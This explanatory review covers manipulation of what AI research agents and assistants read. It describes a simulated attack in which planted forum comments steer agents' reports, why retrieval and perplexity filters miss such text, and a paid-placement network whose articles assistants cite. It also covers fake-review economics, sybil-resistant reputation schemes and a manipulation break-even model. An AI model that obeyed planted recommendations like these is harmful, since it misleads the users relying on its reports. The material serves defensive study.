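Zhang and colleagues first tried blocking eight large platforms for user-generated content. This stops attackers from reaching the agent through those sites, but not through smaller forums or hacked pages. Co-STORM did not search for replacement pages, so the average number it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average grade that a language model gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

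The researchers describe this as a loss of quality, but the loss they measured is very small. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since a report on cancelling a contract can read well without the one tip that a former customer would have given. Nofollow drew much the same objection in 2005, but it removed only the credit for a link, whereas blocking removes everything people wrote.

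The second defense was to screen what the agent retrieves. Having a language model check every community page would add 7–11% to the agent's model calls, and checking all pages would add 33–61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not report how much planted text the checks would catch.

They did test a less resource-intensive method, which measures how predictable the wording is and was designed for attacks that use garbled strings of words. Planted recommendations turned out to be slightly more predictable than genuine comments, so a filter that removes odd wording would be more likely to discard a genuine comment than a planted one. Even if the filter removed predictable wording instead, the best version would pick out the planted text from a random pair of one planted and one genuine comment only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

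The third defense was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. The researchers compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same group, so a check for unusual reports would miss the manipulation. This comparison is lenient, because two reports on the same question are bound to be similar. A fairer baseline would have been two clean runs of the same question. Users also have no clean report to compare with.

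### Why the commercial agents were left out

Zhang and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents. These agents search from the companies' own servers, where outsiders cannot insert text into the results. Attacking them would have required posting false recommendations on the live web and waiting for search engines to index them, which the researchers considered unethical.

The researchers could still examine which pages the commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-generated content (UGC) made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, and 102 community pages appeared in its answers to more than one question in a group. OpenAI Deep Research cited UGC only three times in 748 citations. This suggests that an agent can write reports on these topics without relying openly on forums, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI Deep Research is safe, because an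 agent may read pages that it doesn't cite.

The success rates therefore apply to three open-source agents running a small model from 2024. The 2026 models that Chen, Ren and colleagues tested differed widely, so a current commercial agent may or may not do much better. The Cornell Tech team also did not test how long a planted comment would stay up before a moderator removed it.

### A network of paid accounts

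In *GEOHunter*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Georgia Tech mapped a large existing network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients. The articles, which the paper calls placements, usually carry no advertising label. The accounts are on three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles; Baijiahao, owned by the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, owned by Qihoo 360, which also runs a search engine.

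An ordinary reader cannot tell which articles are placements, so the researchers bought some. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a firm that sells GEO, and used the accounts that published them, one on Bilibili and one on 360kuai, as starting points. From there they repeated the same steps:

1. **Collect.** They gathered the account's other articles, and a language model picked out the names of likely clients from the titles.
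2. **Select.** They kept only names specific and obscure enough that ordinary writers would seldom mention them.
3. **Search.** They searched the platforms for each name and noted every account that had used it in a title.
4. **Judge.** They accepted an account if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were writing about two or more clients, sharing a title about the same client with another account, or publishing about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

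To check the rule, one person classified 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing these signs. The rule had accepted 65 of them, and the person judged that 60 of those belonged to the network, a precision of 92.3%. This is only slightly better than the 90.3% that accepting every account would have achieved, since 65 of the 72 belonged to the network. The sample had only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them.

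The search produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and set aside 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 placements. They had ordered two of these articles themselves and inferred that the rest were promotional. Only 11% of the titles name a client the researchers had identified. They labelled the others by the format of the title, with a trained classifier or from the account's history. A human reader agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. The network is probably larger, because the researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that a search for client names could reach. They could not tell who operates the accounts, so more than one firm may run them.

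The median Bilibili account in this group had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets the researchers found there. With so few followers, the Bilibili accounts depend on search engines and AI assistants to find what they publish. On Baijiahao, the median was in the thousands. Many accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they mix their placements with copied news. In the main group of Bilibili accounts, 68% published a placement as their first article.

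Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promote ordinary goods and services, including consumer goods (36%), health products (17%) and financial services (14%). Ranked lists and buying guides became the most common format, rising from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Assistants were adding web search over the same period.

The accounts also tended to promote the same client in the same weeks. For a typical client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account was active, another account promoted the same client. The figure was 29.4% when the researchers shifted each account's schedule at random. They had used simultaneous publishing as one of the signs for selecting accounts, so they repeated the test without the accounts chosen for that reason alone and found the same pattern. Articles also moved quickly between platforms. Some pairs of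 accounts regularly copied each other's titles, typically within 32 minutes.

Platforms may miss these placements if they look only for unusually busy users. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google advised platforms to set alerts for a small number of users who create a large share of the pages that search engines can index. Such an alert might catch the 116 high-volume accounts, mostly on Baijiahao, that published 27.5% of the placements. It would be less likely to catch the Bilibili accounts, which averaged about 62 placements each in 2025. Software that compares accounts is more likely to catch them, because it can detect shared titles and clients.

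### How much reaches the assistants

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants the kinds of questions that the placements try to answer. They first put nine questions about types of product or service to each assistant, in most cases three times, and traced the pages it cited. Of the 1,580 different pages they could open, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network, depending on which of three definitions they used:

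- **Strict (4.5%).** An account in the network wrote the page. This is only possible on the three platforms the researchers searched.
- **Extended (7.2%).** This adds pages elsewhere whose title closely matches one of the network's articles about the same client, or whose byline names one of its accounts.
- **Broad (20%).** This adds every page that names the client at all.

Suppose a client sells liver pills. An article about the pills from a network account on Baijiahao counts under all three definitions. A copy on a news portal counts under the extended and broad definitions, while an independent newspaper article that mentions the brand counts only under the broad one. Almost two-thirds of the pages in the broad total are there only because they name a client, and some of these are genuine coverage. Meeting any of the definitions does not prove that anyone paid for a page. The researchers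 also chose questions that the network was already targeting, so the range does not apply to AI answers in general.

A second set of questions tested whether the assistants named the clients. It covered 14 lesser-known clients that had published steadily over the previous year and compared each with a leading brand in the same category. The table combines both sets of questions.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Named the client | Named the leader |
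|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
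| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

According to the paper, every assistant cited pages attributable to the network. For ChatGPT, this is true only under the broad definition, so all of those pages could be genuine coverage. The researchers also tested ChatGPT and Gemini through developer interfaces, using older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which may behave differently from the current consumer products.

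Wenxin had the highest share by far, mainly because it often cites Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had published for the clients in the first set of questions, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili, so the platform seems to matter a great deal. Baidu may trust its own platform more or have a more complete index of it.

Across the eight assistants in the second set, 52% of the 334 answers named the client and 68% named the category leader. The gap is surprisingly small for such obscure brands, but the answers came from only 14 questions, each asked many times. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference was not statistically significant. More importantly, they did not measure how often assistants name similar brands that do not buy placements, so we can't tell how much of the 52% is due to the network.

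Clients that published more did not appear in more answers. In the second set, the correlation between the number of placements and the naming rate was slightly negative and could easily have arisen by chance. All 14 clients published regularly, which might have hidden a relationship, so the researchers also tested 40 clients with widely different numbers of placements and found a correlation of practically zero. The category mattered far more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. The researchers could not explain why. Perhaps one or two articles are enough in some categories and further ones add nothing, or perhaps the placements have little effect and the named brands are better known.

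In the first set, 59% of answers that cited a page naming the client also named the client themselves, compared with 15% of answers that cited no such page. This too is an association, because a popular brand will appear on many web pages and in many answers whether or not it pays for placements.

Some individual claims are easier to trace from the placements to the AI answers. 188 accounts had published 1,185 placements for a bicycle maker, many of which called it the "king" in a hierarchy of one king and four queens. Wenxin repeated this in two of its three answers, and Gemini repeated it while citing an article the network had posted on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the bicycle maker's claim to commercial promotion. An official record also seems to limit the placements' influence. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm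 was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalized it, even though some cited articles from the network that defended the firm.

### After the broadcast

China Central Television's demonstration with the Apollo-9 wristband in March 2026 drew public attention to ranked lists. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranking titles fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%, and other formats also grew. But the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall. Of 135 accounts active both before and after the broadcast, 81 used rankings less often afterward, though the typical account changed only a little.

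The bicycle maker's campaign kept to its rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new placements took other forms. Many warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then offered to explain the brand's "real" standing. The articles came from accounts already promoting the company. The change coincided with a bulletin in a regulatory campaign against GEO, but the researchers could not establish whether the accounts were avoiding detection or their clients had asked for something new.

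A filter trained on ranked lists in 2025 would have missed most of these articles, but one that looked for groups of accounts promoting the same obscure brand could still have worked.

### Cause in simulation, scale in the field

Zhang and colleagues know that their planted text caused the recommendations they observed, because the restaurant near Austin did not exist and the agent could not have learned of it elsewhere. But they used software to add the text to pages they had picked from the agent's own searches, and no moderator had a chance to remove it. Their results show that a short comment can change a report once it is on a page the agent reads, but not how often comments actually posted to a site do so.

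*GEOHunter*, by contrast, examines real accounts, articles and answers, and enough of them to show that the trade is large and persistent. But the clients are also real companies, with customers and sometimes press coverage, so an assistant could have named them without the network's help.

Testing an invented product on the live web would combine the advantages of both designs, because an assistant could learn of the product only from the placements. The Apollo-9 demonstration was close to this, but it was a single success on television and can't show how often the method works. Researchers could measure the success rate by ordering placements for many harmless invented products on different platforms and asking the same assistants about them before and after publication. This would require misleading some real users, which is why Zhang and colleagues used a simulation.

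## Fake reviews and cheap identities

Economists who study fake reviews have found ways to measure what paid promotion does for real products without themselves deceiving shoppers. A fake review comes from someone who poses as an ordinary customer while working for the seller or a rival. Its text can sway a shopper, and it also changes the product's average rating, which a shopper or an AI agent may rely on without reading any reviews.

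### How ten reviews move a rating

Twenty reviews that average 3.5 stars add up to 70 stars. Ten false five-star reviews add another 50, and 120 stars over 30 reviews make an average of 4.0. In general, a seller who wants to raise n reviews from an average of a to a target of t needs

n(t − a)/(5 − t)

five-star reviews. The same product would need 40 of them to reach 4.5, because each one lies only half a star above that target. A product with 200 reviews would need ten times as many in both cases, so the method suits products that few people have reviewed.

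Damaging a well-rated competitor takes fewer reviews. If a product has twenty reviews averaging 4.5, four one-star reviews pull it down to 3.9, because one star is much further from the average than five stars are.

### Hotels and restaurants

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared two travel sites with different rules instead of trying to decide which reviews were false. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. In October 2011 they collected the reviews of 2,931 American hotels that had reviews on both sites.

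The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. This gap alone is weak evidence of fake reviews, because the two sites may attract different travellers. The study therefore tested whether the gap varied with a hotel's incentive to cheat. A company with forty hotels has less incentive than the owner of a single hotel, because cheating to help one hotel risks the reputation of all forty. For example, when an executive at one hotel in Ireland's Lynch group solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel and also removed reviews from others in the group.

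For each hotel, the researchers subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. Compared with hotels that had no neighbour within half a kilometre, this difference was 1.9 percentage points higher for hotels that had one, and 4.7 points higher for those with an independent hotel nearby. For five-star reviews, the difference was 2.4 points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owner had several.

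The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. With that many reviews, the estimates imply that an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more false five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to that independent hotel would have about six more false negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain some of the extra five-star reviews. A difference in taste is a less plausible explanation for the negative reviews. TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a hotel more than Expedia's users do because of who owns the building next door, which guests can rarely tell. The method also only compares hotels with each other, so it misses any cheating that all of them do equally.

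Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered as suspicious. These made up about 16% of the total and were more extreme than the rest. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews, while chains had fewer. Suspicious unfavourable reviews were more common for restaurants facing more competition.

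A filter is an imperfect measure of fraud because it may hide honest reviews and miss skilful fakes. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught soliciting fake reviews, and found a similar pattern.

### Reviews bought on Facebook

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) had research assistants monitor private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to review products on Amazon. The assistants monitored the groups from October 2019 to June 2020 and identified about 1,500 of the products. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, though some people probably belonged to several.

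Sellers posted a picture of the product and a few search terms. Reviewers used these to find the product on Amazon, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon's software. Sellers typically asked reviewers to buy the product, wait ten days and post a long five-star review, preferably with photos. The sellers then refunded the price through PayPal, and for about 15% of products they also offered a small commission. Amazon labelled these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewers had bought the product. Amazon bans this practice, and a US federal rule now does too.

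The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw a recruiting post, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Only 94 of them had been on Amazon for less than a month. The high ratings seem to conflict with the finding that restaurants cheat when their reputation is weak, but earlier campaigns may already have raised them. Sales of the products had been falling in the weeks before the posts.

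Once recruiting began, the average rating of each week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks. The products' gains in sales and Amazon search position lasted longer. According to a shorter article by the same researchers, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, average sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week.

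Many sellers cut their prices or advertised at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge otherwise behaved like the rest, but they got little of the expected boost. Compared with these sellers' products, products whose bought reviews stayed up improved by about 16% in sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by sales.

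This is the best evidence in the three studies that fake reviews raise sales, but it depends on a purge that coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic. The comparison controls for changes in demand that affected all products in a given week, but not for a surge in demand for one kind of product.

Some economists have argued that fake reviews don't always harm buyers. In a 2006 model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, the makers of good products can gain the most from buying reviews, which then work like advertising. A good new product may also need a few early reviews before anyone will try it. If so, its ratings should stay high after the seller stops paying.

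In the eight weeks after the last post recruiting paid reviewers, the products' weekly average rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars. Some of that drop was inevitable because the average no longer included the bought five-star reviews. But 4.1 is also lower than the 4.3 the products averaged before recruiting began. The share of one-star reviews rose too, especially for new products, and those reviews focused more on poor quality. Sales declined once the campaigns ended.

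Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited fake reviewers. Sherry He and colleagues judge that it mostly chose the right ones, but the deletions came more than 100 days late on average. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so a seller had usually made the extra sales long before Amazon deleted the reviews.

### Why newcomers pay for free identities

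Amazon can ban a seller or reviewer it catches, but a ban only works if the offender cannot return under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens to a community when new names are free. In each round, a large number of people meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. The table gives the points a player earns in one round.

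| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Cheat** | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see how players have behaved under each name. In every round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they cheat anyone who broke it. Cheating earns a player 2 points instead of 1. In the next round, the offender has to cooperate with a partner who cheats, and earns −1 instead of 1. This two-point loss outweighs the one-point gain as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game.

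If players can change names freely, a cheater can register again, pass for a newcomer and cheat the next partner too. Players could deter this by all cheating forever after the first offence, but then a single typing error or vandal would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when a small share of players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than making newcomers "pay their dues".

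In a simple version, veterans cheat newcomers, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway in their first round. A newcomer scores −1 in that round and 1 in each round after it. An offender who takes a new name therefore loses two points, the same as the punishment under permanent names. But honest newcomers lose two points as well, and each meeting between a veteran and a newcomer produces one point in total instead of two.

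Friedman and Resnick found similar problems in real communities. After an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies discovered an impostor, members agreed to provide information so that a coordinator could verify who they were. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

When a review site hides a new account's reviews or gives them little weight for a period, the restriction may burden honest people more than cheats. A traveller who wants to warn others about one bad hotel gains nothing from a good reputation later, so may not bother. Someone who sells reviews can wait out the period once per account and then use each account many times.

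Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. One is an entry fee for each name, which makes newcomers trustworthy but keeps out people for whom joining is worth less than the fee. The other is a pseudonym that an outside body would issue only once to each person in each community, without revealing anyone's real name to the other members. Offenders could then no longer start again under a new name, and newcomers would not need to pay dues.

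### Reputation scores and sybil identities

Fees and certificates limit how many identities one person can have. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked whether a site could instead calculate reputations so that extra identities are useless. They modeled a community as a network of members who rate or vouch for one another, with reputation scores calculated from that network.

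They proved that this is impossible if the score is symmetric, meaning that it treats all participants alike. Traupman explains that a symmetric score stays the same when somebody relabels the members. It depends only on the pattern of links, not on who the members are.

Suppose that Ben and Carl vouch for Ann, Ann vouches for Ben, and nobody vouches for Mallory. Ann has the highest score and Mallory the lowest. Mallory then registers four new accounts that vouch for one another in exactly the same pattern. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric score, which depends only on the pattern of vouching, must give the false Ann the same score as the real one. Mallory now controls an account that is tied for first place. The only symmetric scores that prevent this kind of gain are those that rank everyone equally.

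A plain average of star ratings is symmetric because every account's rating counts the same. PageRank is also symmetric when its random jumps can land on any page, so a spammer can build a link farm out of new pages.

The proof fails if the calculation starts from an account that the site already trusts, because Mallory cannot copy that account's status. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind resist sybil identities. One rates each account by its best chain of endorsements from the trusted account, multiplying the strengths of the endorsements in the chain.

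If the site trusts Ann, Ann vouches for Ben at a strength of 0.8, and Ben vouches for Mallory at 0.5, then Mallory scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. She can create a thousand accounts and vouch for them all at full strength, but none can score more than 0.4 because every route to them runs through her. She can't lower the score of anyone ranked above her, because their best routes don't pass through her.

This works if adding a step to a route never raises a score, adding more routes doesn't raise it either, and honest members don't vouch for the false accounts. TrustRank has a trusted starting point, but additional routes can raise its scores, so a link farm can still increase the trust it receives by passing that trust around among its own pages.

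Another approach treats each endorsement as a pipe of limited capacity and scores an account by how much trust can flow to it. Traupman mentions such a scheme by Feldman and colleagues. Creating new accounts can't increase the flow that reaches their owner, but the owner may be able to reduce someone else's. Suppose Mallory receives 3 units of trust, and Ann receives 2 directly from the trusted account and 2 more through Mallory. Ann leads 4 to 3. If Mallory stops vouching for her, Ann drops to 2 and Mallory moves ahead.

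Even best-route scoring protects only individual accounts' scores and doesn't limit the combined influence of many accounts. If the site weights reviews by score, Mallory's thousand accounts at 0.4 have as much influence as 400 fully trusted reviewers. To prevent this, the site could make her divide her 0.4 among all the accounts she vouches for.

The right requirement also depends on what a reputation lets its holder obtain. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter conditions than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members work for one another, such as file-sharing networks. In such networks, a false account may be worth creating even if it never gains a high score, because its owner can use it to obtain free work and then abandon it.

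### What each defense makes expensive

The theory of sybil identities, which covers one person with many accounts, may not apply to the Facebook groups, because they recruited many people who could each be using a single genuine account. A certificate that limits everyone to one identity would not stop these recruits from selling five-star reviews. The table compares the main defenses by what someone would need to post a false review under each.

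| Defense | What a false review requires | How a seller can respond | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | A purchase or booking | Refund real customers | People who bought elsewhere cannot take part |
| Account age and history | An older account with past reviews | Recruit people who have one | First-time reviewers count for less |
| Entry fee | A payment for each account | Pay it if the review is worth more | Occasional reviewers stay away |
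| One identity per person | A different person for each review | Recruit more people | Everyone must register with the issuer |
| Detection of groups | Reviewers with few links to other cheating sellers | Spread the work among more people | Products with the same loyal customers may look suspicious |
| Later deletion | A new campaign after each purge | Make the sales first | Some genuine reviews may disappear |

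Requiring a verified purchase works better against attacks on competitors than against self-promotion. A seller who buys a fake review of their own product gets most of the product's price back from Amazon as sale proceeds. To post a verified one-star review of a rival's product, the seller has to pay the rival full price, and may share the benefit with every other competitor. He et al. give this as a reason why fake negative reviews are unlikely on Amazon. Mayzlin et al. found signs of them on TripAdvisor, where posting a review was free.

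Account history did little to stop the Facebook trade, because sellers recruited only people in the United States who had already written Amazon reviews. They also wrote better than bots or low-paid foreign workers with limited English, and Amazon's software was less likely to catch their reviews.

Group detection exploits a shortage of reviewers that sellers can't easily overcome. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* explains that sellers have to buy their reviews from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers turn up on otherwise largely unrelated products. The researcher's team combined data from the Facebook groups with a large collection of Amazon reviews and could tell from these clusters, with high accuracy, which products had fake reviews.

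Shared reviewers can be a strong sign that sellers bought reviews from the same pool. Suppose two sellers each buy 50 reviews from the same 1,000 people. If they choose reviewers at random, their products will share 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 reviewers on average. Two products with 50 honest reviews each, drawn at random from a million customers, would share an average of 0.0025. Real customers don't choose products at random, so a humidifier and its replacement filters will share many more. But several shared reviewers are harder to explain when the products are unrelated, such as a humidifier, a bug zapper and a dental flosser. *GEOHunter* used similar evidence to find accounts that published placements.

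A seller can reduce the overlap by recruiting reviewers from a larger pool, but then has to find more people who will cheat and keep quiet about it. This is harder than asking the existing reviewers to write differently.

Detectors that examine only the text have no such advantage. In 2011, Ott and colleagues hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write fake hotel reviews. The fakes differed reliably from genuine reviews, which were, for example, more specific about the layout of rooms. Mayzlin and colleagues point out that the hired writers had never visited the hotels, so a detector based on these differences might not catch an employee who knows the building.

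### What an agent can check

Language models have made a review's text an even weaker clue to whether it is fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish model-written product reviews from real ones, so an agent cannot expect to remove fakes by judging the prose. A model can also write the review for a recruit who has never used the product, but it can't supply the recruit, the account or the purchase.

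An AI agent can read every review of a product, which a shopper is unlikely to do, and sort them by date to find changes that the overall average hides. Suppose a product has 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, many of them bought, and then receives 20 honest ones averaging 4.1. The overall rating drops only to 4.43, which a site may display as 4.4. An agent that separates the last 20 reviews would find the larger drop from 4.5 to 4.1, and can check whether the new one-star reviews complain about the same fault.

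The Nautilus interviewee similarly advises human shoppers to look for recent positive reviews that seem real, with few one-star ratings among them. This helps after a fake-review campaign has ended. During a campaign, many of the most recent reviews are bought, so an agent that gives recent reviews more weight would be easier to mislead. It would do better to compare reviews from several periods and treat a sudden burst of five-star reviews as a reason for caution.

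An agent could also look at what else the reviewers have reviewed. Researchers collected some of this information from Amazon's public pages, but they needed an enormous amount of it to find the clusters. An agent buying one humidifier is unlikely to collect that much. A separate service could map the network in advance and let agents consult it. More often, though, an agent sees only a search extract, an average rating and perhaps a few quoted reviews, and can't examine the accounts.

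The site has much better evidence, such as payment details, network addresses and the reviews it has deleted. In February 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, and some of them were the books' own authors and publishers. Amazon had held this account data all along. But it doesn't see the refunds that sellers on Facebook arrange in private messages and pay through PayPal.

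An agent may have an advantage over a site that shows everyone the same average rating, because it works for a particular user. It could start from reviewers whose past opinions matched the user's own experience, or from publications the user trusts. A seller can't give new accounts that status. But most people have reviewed too few products for an agent to find reviewers who match them, and a trusted reviewer can still sell an opinion.

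Experiments with shopping agents suggest that a manipulated rating would often affect their choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes ABxLab, an earlier test in which researchers changed the prices, ratings, order and promotional wording of products shown to several agents. These changes shifted the agents' choices substantially and predictably. Relying on ratings is reasonable if they are honest, since a shopper should usually prefer the better-rated of two similar products. But a seller who gets ten false reviews onto a site can then influence an agent without writing any text aimed at it.

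*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on 200 cases each of online shopping, job recruitment and scientific paper review. For these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created inferior options and rewrote text to introduce a bias. The paper concludes that such biases can easily distort the models' recommendations. Several of the models are well behind current ones.

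In both experiments, the researchers gave the agents altered information directly. A real seller would first have to get false reviews past the site's checks and keep them up until an agent read them. The Amazon study measured that part of the process, but with human buyers. A study combining the two approaches would need to have an agent choose among products whose bought reviews have been identified, once with those reviews included and once with them deleted.

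Sites could already help agents by labelling suspicious reviews instead of silently removing them. In laboratory experiments by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020), cited by He and colleagues, flagging fake reviews but leaving them visible increased people's trust in the site. An agent could use such labels to exclude suspicious reviews from the average rating and to avoid a seller who had bought many of the reviews, without seeing anyone's private account data.

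## What manipulation costs and what it earns

Sellers pay for reviews, links and placements because they expect to earn the money back. A countermeasure can therefore succeed without catching every attempt, as long as the typical attempt loses money. Demand Media estimated an article's earnings before commissioning it, and a manipulator can estimate a placement's earnings in a similar way.

### A break-even model

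The profit on a placement is

days online × answers or visits reached per day × share of people who buy × margin per sale − cost of the placement

The margin is what the seller keeps from a sale after paying for the product. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, calls the share of recipients who buy the "conversion rate" and treats it as the basis of spam's whole value.

In an invented example, a company pays $50 for an article that gets its product into 20 AI answers a day. If 2% of the people who read those answers buy the product at a margin of $10, the article earns 20 × 0.02 × $10 = $4 a day, and the company breaks even after 12.5 days. The company makes a profit of $70 if the article stays up for 30 days, but loses $10 if the platform removes it after 10 days.

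Each countermeasure acts mainly on one term. The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Term | Countermeasures | Change in the example | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days online | Removing the page, seizing the domain | 10 days instead of 30 | −$10 |
| Answers or visits reached | Demotion, filters at retrieval, an agent that distrusts the page | 10 a day instead of 20 | $10 |
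| Share who buy | Warning labels, blocked payments | 0.5% instead of 2% | −$20 |
| Margin per sale | Forced refunds, goods lost to customs | $5 instead of $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the placement | Account fees, verified purchase | $130 instead of $50 | −$10 |

The first four terms are multiplied together, so a defender who brings any one of them to zero eliminates the revenue. The cost is only subtracted, so raising it doesn't stop every seller. Raising it to $130 leaves the seller in the example with no profit, but a seller with a margin of $100 would still make more than $1,000.

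The example also assumes that the article gets into AI answers. If only one article in ten does, the average article earns $12 and the company loses an average of $38 on each. If an article costs $2, the same success rate leaves an average profit of $10. But in the test by Chen, Hong and colleagues, only 0.22% of spam sites ended up in AI answers. At that rate, the average article would earn about 26 cents, less than the $2 it cost.

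### Pages full of advertisements

Some spammers sell nothing themselves and earn money from advertisements on their pages. In *Fashion Crimes* (2011), Moore, Leontiadis and Christin estimated what such pages earned from searches for trending topics. They repeatedly collected Google and Yahoo results for these topics between July 2010 and April 2011. They used a trained classifier and manual checks to identify 629 sites that consisted mostly of advertisements and recycled text.

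They estimated each site's visitors from the popularity of the search and the site's position in the results. They based the effect of position on an earlier experiment, in which 43% of users clicked the first result and 17% the second. Together the sites received about 4.3 million visits a month.

The researchers then assumed that 2% of visitors clicked an advertisement, at 97 cents a click, and added smaller amounts for banners and sales commissions. This comes to 2.3 cents a visit, or about $97,600 a month for all the sites before costs. The average was $155 per site, barely more than the $140 a month that one hosting company charged for a server. Google also generally kept 32% of the revenue from its advertisements. But a few sites received most of the visits, so some operators probably did well while many earned almost nothing.

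Other spammers used the same searches to distribute malicious software, often a fake antivirus program that frightened people into paying for it. About 49,000 visits a month reached such pages without triggering Google's malware warnings. Records from three fake antivirus businesses showed that 2.16% of the people exposed paid, on average $58 each. At that rate, the pages would earn $1.25 a visit, 55 times as much as the advertisements did, or about $61,000 a month. A high-margin scam can therefore survive on very little traffic, so halving its visibility may not stop it.

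Both kinds of site did best on the topics where they had least to gain. Pages full of advertisements appeared in the top ten for 60% of the topics that drew fewer than 1,000 searches a day at their peak, but for only 17% of those with more than 100,000. They were also rarer on topics with expensive advertising, although their owners would have preferred those. Moore and colleagues suggest that stronger legitimate pages crowded them out. Manipulators of AI answers face a similar trade-off in data voids, where a page has little competition but few people ask the question.

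The study period included the launch of Panda, Google's 2011 update against low-quality sites. Afterwards, monthly visits from Google to the advertising sites fell by 47%, while visits from Yahoo and Bing, which shared search results at the time, rose by 11%, so Google's update probably caused the drop. Total visits fell by 31%. At 2.3 cents a visit, this would cut the sites' combined income from about $106,000 a month to $74,000. Profit could fall much more sharply, because server rent stays the same. A site that earned $155 and paid $140 in rent would go from a profit of $15 to a loss of $33.

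Google had a conflict of interest because it supplied the advertisements on most of these pages. Visits from its search engine fell by 41% for sites that carried Google's advertisements and by 93% for sites that carried only other companies' advertisements. Favouritism cannot explain the whole difference, because the second group also lost 75% of its visits from Yahoo and Bing, whose rankings Google did not control.

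### Counterfeit shops

Real orders are better evidence than estimated advertising income. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) found a way to track orders at shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. Margins in this trade were very high. A copy of a $2,400 handbag might sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. One supplier delivered about 256,000 orders in nine months, while customs authorities stopped about 19,000.

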